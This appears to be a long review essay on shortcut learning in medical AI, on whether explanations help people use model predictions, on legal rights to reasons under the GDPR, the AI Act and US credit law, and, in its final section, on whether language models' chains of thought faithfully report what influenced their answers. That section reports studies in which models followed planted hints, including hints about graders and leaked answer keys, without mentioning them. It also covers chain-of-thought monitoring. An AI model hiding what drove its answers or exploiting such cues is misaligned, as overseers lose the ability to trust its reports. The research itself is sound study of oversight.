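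Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each picture with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They take the drop as evidence that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, though they acknowledge that the new pictures may have been harder. The results also show that the models were using the pictures. If GPT-5 had ignored them, it would have given the same answers both times and been right on at most 17% of the altered questions. It was right on 52%, so it must have switched to the correct answer on at least a third of them.

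All these models now have successors, which may behave differently. The newer models tested did not always handle missing images better. GPT-4o scored only 3% on the 175 questions without pictures because it usually declined to answer, while GPT-5 guessed. Asadi and colleagues also found that new versions of a model sometimes described missing images more often than old ones.

The benchmarks were still easy to exploit in September 2026, when *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks using openly available models, including versions of Qwen and MedGemma. Across 13 configurations, average accuracy was 63% with the full input, 54% without the image and 30% with only the answer options.

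Wang and colleagues also identified some of the cues. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, as often happens when an examiner tries to make the right answer precise. They rewrote options to remove the difference without changing the correct answer, and accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. The models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the unchanged wrong options less often. This suggests that the models had been relying on length, although the new wording may also have made the rewritten wrong options more plausible.

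Removing shortcuts from a benchmark can bias its scores downward. Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. On the microscopy benchmark, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, which is worse than guessing. The procedure kept the questions whose wording led all three models to a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues' cleaned set of 1,000 questions probably has the same bias, since models that saw only the text got 5% right.

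A benchmark designed to prevent shortcuts gives a fairer test. *NeuroQA* (Abbasi, Nerrise and colleagues, 2026) contains 56,953 questions about brain scans, with the answers balanced so that the wording gives little away. The best general-purpose model got 47.5% of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions right, slightly less than the 49.4% achieved by always giving the most common answer to each type of question without seeing a scan. So there is no sign that the model got anything useful from the scans. But two clinicians who looked at the scans averaged only 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions. Many of the correct answers come from precise measurements or clinical records that nobody can read off a scan by eye, so the low scores may be due as much to the questions as to the models.

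### Searching through thousands of possible cues

Removing the whole image can't expose a shortcut inside it, such as a hospital's text marker. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for these shortcuts without first guessing what they are. The method starts with a list of about 20,000 common English words, plus some medical terms. A separate program that matches pictures to words scores how well each word fits each picture. For each word, the method then finds the direction in the model's internal activations that best predicts the word's scores.

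To test whether a concept matters, they calculate how much the model's answer would change if its activations moved slightly in that direction. For concept k, the importance is

ψₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∇S(aᵢ) · vₖ,

where aᵢ is the list of activations for picture i, vₖ is the direction for the concept, and S is the log probability of the answer of interest, such as "malignant". They repeat the calculation on resampled sets of pictures and use a strict threshold, since some of 20,000 words would otherwise seem important by chance.

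They applied the method to OpenFlamingo models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, which judged whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the concepts that raised the predicted risk were "tattoo" and "purpura", a purple rash. The pictures that best matched these concepts showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy, not tattoos or purpura. When the researchers drew purple dots on pictures of skin, the smaller model's predicted risk rose. With example cases in the prompt, the dots still raised the predicted risk for dark skin but no longer for light skin, as the ranking had suggested.

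The larger model predicted a lower risk when the background was a face, neck or scalp, which the researchers also confirmed with altered pictures. On chest X-rays, one of the top concepts for telling normal from abnormal was "wiring". It matched pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. Janizek and colleagues report no test with altered images for the wires, so the model's reliance on them is plausible but unconfirmed.

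In tests with simple shapes, where the researchers knew how much each feature mattered, the method worked for six pairs of features and failed for the two that concerned position in the picture. It also needs access to the model's gradients, which companies don't provide for their commercial models. The OpenFlamingo models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current systems, so the findings don't show whether current systems have the same shortcuts.

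### What exposed each shortcut

| Study | Did the model rely on a shortcut? | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues, pneumonia X-rays | Very probably, on signs of the hospital | A new hospital, then altered training data |
| DeGrave and colleagues, COVID-19 X-rays | Yes, on text markers and similar cues | New hospitals and examination of the model |
| Lapuschkin and colleagues, horse pictures | Yes, on the source tag | Heat maps, then altered pictures |
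| D'Amour and colleagues, kidney injury | Yes, on the timing and choice of tests | Altered records |
| Asadi and colleagues, text-only X-ray model | Yes, it had no images | Removal of the images |
| Asadi and colleagues, frontier models | Unclear when they have the image | Removal of the images |
| Wang and colleagues, medical quizzes | Yes, partly on the wording of options | Rewritten options |
| Janizek and colleagues, skin lesions | Yes, on ink and part of the body | Concept ranking, then altered pictures |
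| Janizek and colleagues, chest X-rays | Probably, on wires and leads | Concept ranking only |

People who favour validation can cite most of this evidence in support. Researchers can test a model's behaviour on data from a new hospital or on altered inputs without understanding the network. Even in the studies that looked inside a model, the proof usually came from altering the input. London's validation programme, which includes tests on varied data, would probably have caught several of these shortcuts before any patient depended on the model.

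Some tests, such as removing each input in turn, don't require a prior suspicion, and Asadi and colleagues recommend doing this routinely. But most tests that alter inputs start from someone's guess about what might be wrong. D'Amour and colleagues thought of shifting the times in hospital records because they knew how hospitals order blood tests. They also found that a model's performance on one such test usually did little to predict its performance on another, so passing a dozen gives only limited reassurance about the next. With the horse pictures and the skin lesions, the guess came from examining the model. If explanations could reliably supply such guesses, that would be a strong reason to use them even where validation is thorough.

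### Whether explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspected

The best-known demonstrations don't settle whether explanation methods can reveal that a model relies on the wrong inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, but they had chosen the training pictures to produce that mistake. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

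They created such networks for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and pictures of dogs. In the training images for one class, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of these images moved to the class associated with it, and as clean if fewer than 10% moved whichever cue they added.

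The researchers tested six methods: four kinds of saliency map, one method that measures reliance on concepts the user names, and one that ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the researchers knew the cue and chose images that contained it, the saliency maps usually highlighted the tag or stripes but did badly with the blur. The maps also tended to highlight the tag in images that had one, even when the network did not rely on it.

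Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar the maps from a network with a shortcut were to those from a clean network on images without the cue, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. This is less obvious from the numbers than they suggest, because for the tag, three of the four kinds of map had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity on the paper's scale. But the engineer has no clean network for comparison, and a different map doesn't tell her that a tag is responsible.

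The experiment with people is more convincing. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Half the groups received no warning about shortcuts. In those groups, the median rating for a classifier with a shortcut was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three types of explanation. The explanations may have made people slightly more doubtful, but didn't lead them to reject the classifier. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw the concept method gave the classifier a median rating below 3.

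Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied later that year, in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), that the explanations contain more information than people can see in them. They pointed out that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, since even pure noise explanations can score 0.996. Instead, they trained a program to tell from an explanation whether the model behind it had a shortcut. They used 100 image classifiers with each shortcut and 100 without, and held back 30 of each for testing. On simple pictures of shapes, the program was right between 71% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the shortcut was a stripe, the program detected it from saliency maps 90% of the time, even on pictures from the affected class that had no stripe.

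This does differ from Adebayo and colleagues' result, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The program learned from explanations of 70 classifiers known to have the same shortcut, so someone already had to know about the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues present their finding as a reason to develop better ways of extracting the information.

Adebayo and colleagues found that a concept method works only if the user thinks to test the right concept. The 2026 concept ranking removes much of that difficulty by testing 20,000 words. A person still had to look at the pictures labelled "tattoo" and recognise the ink. Other researchers had already reported that skin-lesion models rely on ink, which must have made the ink easier to recognise. No one has repeated the 200-participant experiment with such a ranking, so it isn't clear how often other people would spot a shortcut this way.

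Many repairs also require knowing which cue the model relies on. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared ways to stop a network from relying on a known confounder, such as a patient's sex in X-rays where sex was correlated with fluid around the lungs. The best results came from rebalancing the training images to weaken the correlation while also training the network to separate information about the disease from information about the confounder. Every method they compared needs training images labeled for the confounder, so developers can't use any of them against an unidentified shortcut.

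## What explanations do for people who use a prediction or are subject to it

Most people who use a model's predictions or are subject to them cannot repair the model. A doctor has to decide whether to follow a prediction about her patient, and an applicant turned down by a bank may want to know why. An explanation might help either of them even if it revealed no shortcut in the model.

### Accurate advice and the decisions people make with it

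Buijsman argues that accuracy is the wrong number to cite in defence of an opaque model. In medicine, hiring and lending, a person usually makes the final decision. The model's accuracy carries over to that decision only if the person follows the advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong, and experiments suggest that people are bad at this. The trials London wants would reveal this problem, which a model's test score does not show.

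Buijsman's first example is an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people to judge whether reviews were fake, with 16 reviews each. The participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Among those who saw no explanation, accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. Buijsman describes the AI as 86% accurate and concludes that people ignored good advice.

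The AI's general accuracy was 86%, but the researchers picked reviews for the experiment so that it was right on half of them, to see how people handled both right and wrong advice. Anyone who followed every recommendation would have scored 50%.

The participants failed to tell good advice from bad. They kept their first answer 72% of the time when it was right and the AI was wrong, and 70% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right.

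A rough calculation shows how much the choice of reviews matters. Let h be the share of reviews that people first get right and a the share that the AI gets right. Let k be how often people keep a right answer against wrong advice, and s how often they switch from a wrong answer to right advice. If the two make independent errors, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with, the final accuracy is

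ha + h(1 − a)k + (1 − h)as.

With h = 0.555, a = 0.5, k = 0.72 and s = 0.30, this comes to 54%, which matches the observed result. With a = 0.86 and the same stubbornness, it comes to 65%. So an aid that really was right 86% of the time would probably have helped these people a good deal, though they would still have been much less accurate than the aid alone. This supports a weaker version of Buijsman's general point than his example suggests.

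His other main example concerns people who rely on advice too much. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged 44 applications for a software job that required mathematics. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so he knew which candidates were good. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others had an AI aid and knew roughly how accurate it was. The table gives approximate results for the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

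| Aid | Accuracy of the aid alone | Recruiters' correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75–76% | 29–30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74–75% | 19 |
| Near-perfect | Over 99% | 85% | 19 |

People usually cite this experiment for the finding that recruiters did worse with the stronger aid than with the weaker one. That finding is based on a ten-point score that combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, and it is statistically borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06). When decisions are scored only as right or wrong, the gap is about one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.5). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a stronger claim from a book by Ethan Mollick, that recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with no AI at all, but in the paper's results they did slightly better.

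In the table, recruiters whose aid was ten points more accurate made no visibly better decisions, and they did about ten points worse than the aid would have done alone. They also spent about a third less time on each application than recruiters with the weaker aid. Carelessness can't fully explain the results, though, because recruiters with the near-perfect aid overruled it about 15% of the time and were nearly always wrong to do so.

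People seem to adjust too little to what they are told about a model's accuracy. In another experiment that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

### Whether explanations improve the decisions

Dell'Acqua's recruiters saw recommendations without reasons, so his experiment doesn't show whether reasons would have helped. Many earlier experiments seemed to show that reasons help. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with photographs of meals, for example, even people who had both advice and explanations did slightly worse than the AI alone. When the AI is that much better, an explanation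 can raise people's scores merely by persuading them to agree with it.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw highlighted words or a written argument for the answer.

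On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right and the AI alone got 84%. Together they got 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so these effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, highlights made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were obvious.

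The researchers also tried explanations that a person had written or selected, and these did no better. That result is weaker evidence than it sounds. For the logic questions, the researchers condensed explanations from a preparation book and wrote their own plausible arguments for the wrong options. These explanations argued for an answer but didn't show what the model relied on, so they couldn't have alerted anyone to bad reasoning inside the model.

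Telling people how reliable the AI is may be more useful than giving them explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed another experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that people who knew the model's accuracy were better at judging when to rely on it than people who saw heat maps.

Schemmer and colleagues got a somewhat better result from explanations. Half their participants saw the words that LIME had identified as most influential. They switched to correct advice 39% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group, and kept their own correct answers 69% of the time, almost as often as the other group. Their accuracy rose by 2.5 percentage points after the advice, while the other group's fell by 1.6. The explanations made people slightly better at telling good advice from bad, but the two groups' final accuracies did not differ significantly.

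### A readable model that people used no better

The highlights in these experiments came from separate explanation methods, which Rudin distrusts. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models directly, in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with help from a linear model that used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models' predictions were almost always the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

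People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. They would have done better by following it more closely, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, which made their predicted prices far too high. People who saw the weights had the information they needed to spot the error, but they corrected the price less than people who saw a black box. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower prices.

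The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with the readable versions then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the weights. Neither change shows that seeing the weights is better than not seeing them, but the results suggest a hospital could avoid some of the harm by asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the model's.

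### Evidence from clinicians

Results from amateurs judging apartments may not apply to professionals. In a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with heat maps raised it by 4.4 points.

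The researchers also used models that they had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in very old patients. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from slight harm to a benefit of about seven points. So the heat maps did not reliably protect clinicians from a model that relied on the wrong inputs, although such protection is one of the main things people hope explanations will provide.

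*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews similar research and rates only eight studies, about 16% of the total, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They got 82.5% right on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the last gain was not significant.

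Results were slightly better with explanations in all three comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.3 points, so explanations may have a small benefit that would be hard to detect in studies of this size. The prediction itself had a much larger effect, whether helpful or harmful.

Patients might gain more from explanations than doctors do. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports that seeing the reasons for an AI's prediction moved ordinary readers of radiology reports towards the right answer when both they and the AI were wrong. An explanation can help by making a person think again about the case, even if the AI's answer is wrong.

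### Whether better explanations would do more

Buijsman accepts that explanations have made little difference in most experiments, but says they also failed to help people predict what the model would do, which is a common test of understanding. If he is right, the experiments show that current methods don't convey understanding, and we can learn little from them about what understanding would achieve.

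Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' results count against this reply, because their participants became better at predicting the two-input model's output but used the model no better. However, to catch a model's mistakes, a person must not only know how it works but also notice what is unusual about the case and know why it matters. The pneumonia doctors could object to the asthma rule because they already knew that asthma was dangerous.

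*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) gives better support for the reply. It treats reliance as partly a choice about effort, in which people check an explanation only if doing so is easier than solving the problem themselves and if mistakes have consequences for them. In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, people with explanations accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. Harder explanations increased this overreliance, and larger bonuses for correct answers reduced it.

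Explanations are unusually useful for a maze, because anyone can check the answer by tracing the suggested path to see whether it reaches the exit. A list of the inputs that raised a patient's predicted risk does not show whether the prediction is correct, even if the list perfectly reflects how the model made it.

Research on chatbots fits this distinction. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were cited or the explanations were visibly inconsistent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while those who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.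 This second study's finding is only a correlation, and people who already distrust an AI may be the ones who look for evidence. Still, both studies suggest that users gain most from something they can check independently of the AI.

Buijsman also cites an experiment in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot that later became less accurate. Those who had received only answers kept relying on it as before, and he thinks explanations reduce that risk by keeping people alert. A short test with a steady error rate would miss this benefit.

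The reply is right that the experiments don't rule out better explanations, but it is a weaker reason to expect large gains from understanding alone. The experiments also don't settle whether interpretability is worth having, because most of them concern people who must judge one case after another, often in under a minute. The pneumonia team examined a rule before anyone used the model, with specialists at hand and no patient waiting. Explanations could be useful for that kind of review even if they help little with quick decisions.

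### Whether people are owed reasons

Some philosophers think explanations matter even if they never improve a decision. According to Buijsman's summary, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on an interest in "informed self-advocacy". She argues that people need to find their way through systems of rules to reach their own goals, and to hold someone to account when a decision is mistaken or unfair. They can't do either without knowing how the rules treat them.

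Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records show a default that belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank's model may be very accurate overall, but the applicant can't correct the mistake unless she learns that the default counted against her. If the records are right and she wants to improve her chances next year, she also needs to know how changing an input would affect her score, such as whether closing a credit card would raise or lower it.

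Buijsman mentions related arguments from autonomy and democratic legitimacy. According to the legitimacy argument, an institution that uses AI gains power over people and can hold that power legitimately only if it explains its decisions, even if the decisions are as good as they could be.

He also considers a less demanding alternative. An institution could publish what its system is for, what it predicts, how accurate it is and how it treats different groups, without explaining any individual decision. This would let people object to the system as a whole, but it wouldn't help the applicant whose record wrongly shows a default, because a system can be acceptable in general and still be mistaken about her.

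The case against requiring explanations is strongest in medicine. Jocelyn Maclure argued in 2021 that opaque systems fail the standard of public reason, which requires those who hold power to justify it in terms that citizens could accept. Defenders of opaque medical AI reply that if this means doctors or officials must know how a model reaches its outputs, nobody has settled how much understanding is enough, and insisting on it may make care less accurate. If it means only that someone must have good public reasons for permitting the model, they argue, a regulator can supply those by testing its safety and accuracy, even if the model is opaque.

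This answer works well for a tool that reads heart traces, at least where the risks are low. The patient wants a correct diagnosis, doesn't have to defend her conduct, and can get a second test. It works less well for the loan applicant, because a regulator's reasons for approving the bank's model give her nothing she can use to correct her record or plan for next year. The strength of a person's claim to an explanation therefore seems to depend on what they could do with it, even when the model is accurate.

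Explaining individual decisions also makes a model easier to game, as with FICO's debt ratio.

### Giving the AI a different job

Buijsman doesn't want to keep opaque models out of every important decision, even if decisions need explanations and these models can't supply good ones. He thinks people need to be able to explain the decision, which they can sometimes do without explaining the model, provided the model's output is not itself the decision.

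One of Buijsman's examples is a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish them, rather than predicting whether a patient has sepsis. The doctor can then use the test results to justify her diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI read each scan separately, and a woman went on to further tests if either flagged her scan. He reports that this was more efficient than using two radiologists and found more cancers. A health insurer let an AI approve straightforward claims and sent all the others to employees, who judged them without seeing the AI's assessment.

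*Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues that combining independent judgements from people and AI is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The paper reuses data from several experiments, including Bansal and colleagues'. Keeping the two judgements separate also keeps people from following advice too much or too little.

The arrangement still leaves some important decisions opaque. If the sepsis system fails to suggest a test, the doctor can explain her diagnosis by the tests she ran, but she and the patient may never learn what the system overlooked. The insurer's version is safer because the AI can only approve claims. A person considers every claim that is rejected, and the claimant can ask that person why.

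Buijsman concedes that his argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better outcomes than the alternatives when people use it. That would leave only the argument about what people are owed.

### What the law asks for

European and American law already give people some rights to reasons. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects, except in certain cases, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome. The article doesn't mention an explanation. A recital in the preamble does, but recitals are not binding.

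Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an account of the individual decision. The EU Court of Justice largely settled this in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the firm had used and how.

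The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the customer couldn't be expected to understand it. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

Article 15 now requires disclosure of the relevant inputs and at least part of the association between them and the prediction. The Court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which covers only the changes it describes.

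The rules cover only decisions made by a machine alone, but they can still apply when an employee signs off on whatever a credit score implies. In 2023 the Court ruled that the score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording concerns the decision more than the model, which is close to what Buijsman recommends. The main elements would presumably include the most important inputs, but the article doesn't expressly require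 the organisation to explain how those inputs affected the model's output.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems, including those that define which systems are high-risk, but it did not propose postponing Article 86. If Article 86 applies before the definitions do, it is unclear which decisions it covers in the meantime.

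In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation require lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit, or to tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't simply say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But under the official commentary on the regulation, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

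| Law | Relevant inputs | Inferred association |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | Yes | In part |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably the main ones | Not expressly |
| US credit notices | Yes, the principal ones | No |

US rules require a lender that denies credit to name the main reasons, but not to explain how each one counted against the applicant. This is enough for an applicant who wants to find a wrong entry in her record. If the reason given is "length of residence", she can also guess that hers was too short, but if it is "number of credit cards", she can't tell whether she has too many or too few.

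The EU ruling and the American commentary both require an account of what the lender actually used, so a plausible explanation is not enough. A lender can see the reasons directly in a short scoring formula, but has to calculate them for a black box, using methods that often give different answers.

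## Whether the argument holds for large language models

A lender has to calculate the reasons behind a credit score, but a user can ask a large language model to explain its answer. Nothing in the model's training, though, guarantees that the explanation describes how it reached that answer. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text (the prompt) and produce more text, one word or part of a word at a time. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, then to give answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A model produces an explanation of its answer in the same way as it produces any other text.

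The pneumonia net had only one task to test, but people use a single language model to draft letters, write software and ask about a rash. No test set represents everything they might type, so what Doshi-Velez and Kim call incompleteness is normal for these models. Validation is still possible for a narrow use. A hospital that only wants to sort referral letters can test a language model on letters its staff have already sorted, as it would any other classifier.

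The two questions also change. Text has no fixed columns to rank by importance, so people want to know which parts of the prompt affected the answer. They also want to know what steps inside the model led from the prompt to the answer, rather than see a curve for each input. Researchers can partly answer the first question as LIME does, by deleting or changing a passage and running the model again, but a long prompt contains too many combinations of passages to try them all. Asking the model to explain its answer would be much easier, but the explanation would have to be faithful to how the model produced the answer.

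### Testing stated reasons with planted hints

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Unlike an explanation requested afterwards, this working can influence the answer, because the model processes it while producing the answer. The chain of thought is therefore a more promising source for a faithful account of how the model reached its answer.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested whether such accounts leave things out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the study and repeats its design. In both studies, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint is very probably the reason, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

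The Anthropic researchers used six types of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

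Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 questions with six types of hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. One type, reordering the options, rarely changed an answer. The other five, all written hints, changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
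| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The rate at which individual models were open about hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The models were most open about hints that involved breaking rules, which makes their openness more useful for detecting cheating than for detecting flattery of users.

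These percentages depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the Anthropic study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably made the models more likely to mention them. An earlier paper, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), reported 59% for R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Comparisons between models within one study are more trustworthy than any single figure.

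The measured rate also depends on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the main figures, Young used another language model to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which began with a search for phrases such as "the professor believes", put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the professor hint it gave 97.3%, compared with the judge's 53.9%. So the reasoning apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but often gave other grounds for the professor's answer. In those cases, a reader would have learned what the professor believed, but not that this had changed the model's answer.

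Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the chain of thought. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that they left it out because the prompt told them to select one option.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi et al., 2026) reports a similar test of commercial models on 100 medical exam questions. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which all now have successors, got between 86% and 92% right without hints. When the prompt ended by stating that a wrong option was correct, they chose that option 74%, 80% and 85% of the time, respectively. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of these runs, and the other two models' almost never did. Following the hint may be reasonable,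 since a user may know the answer, but a patient who read an explanation that left out the hint would think the symptoms alone supported the diagnosis.

Afolabi and colleagues also removed the information behind each reasoning step from the question, one step at a time. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated reasoning often didn't determine it. This is weak evidence because a model can use several findings and still reach the same answer without one of them. For example, if a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, pneumonia remains the likely diagnosis when any one of these is missing. The researchers add that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, but each model had given only 8 to 14 wrong answers, and overall accuracy fell slightly.

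Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped, with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model seems to have had another reason for saying yes. Reasoning models did better than others but were not entirely faithful. Models have also written detailed reasoning about medical images that they were never given.

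### Using the reasoning anyway

A chain of thought can leave out a cause and still be useful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several AI companies and universities recommend reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call this method imperfect but promising, and warn that it may be fragile. *Monitoring Monitorability* supports their recommendation with tests in which monitors that read the reasoning caught more than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

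If a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat, someone should investigate. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because the hint tests suggest that models often leave out what influenced them.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought works only while the model writes its reasoning down. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026).

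Developers may be able to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model for the mutual information between its reasoning R and its output Y,

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

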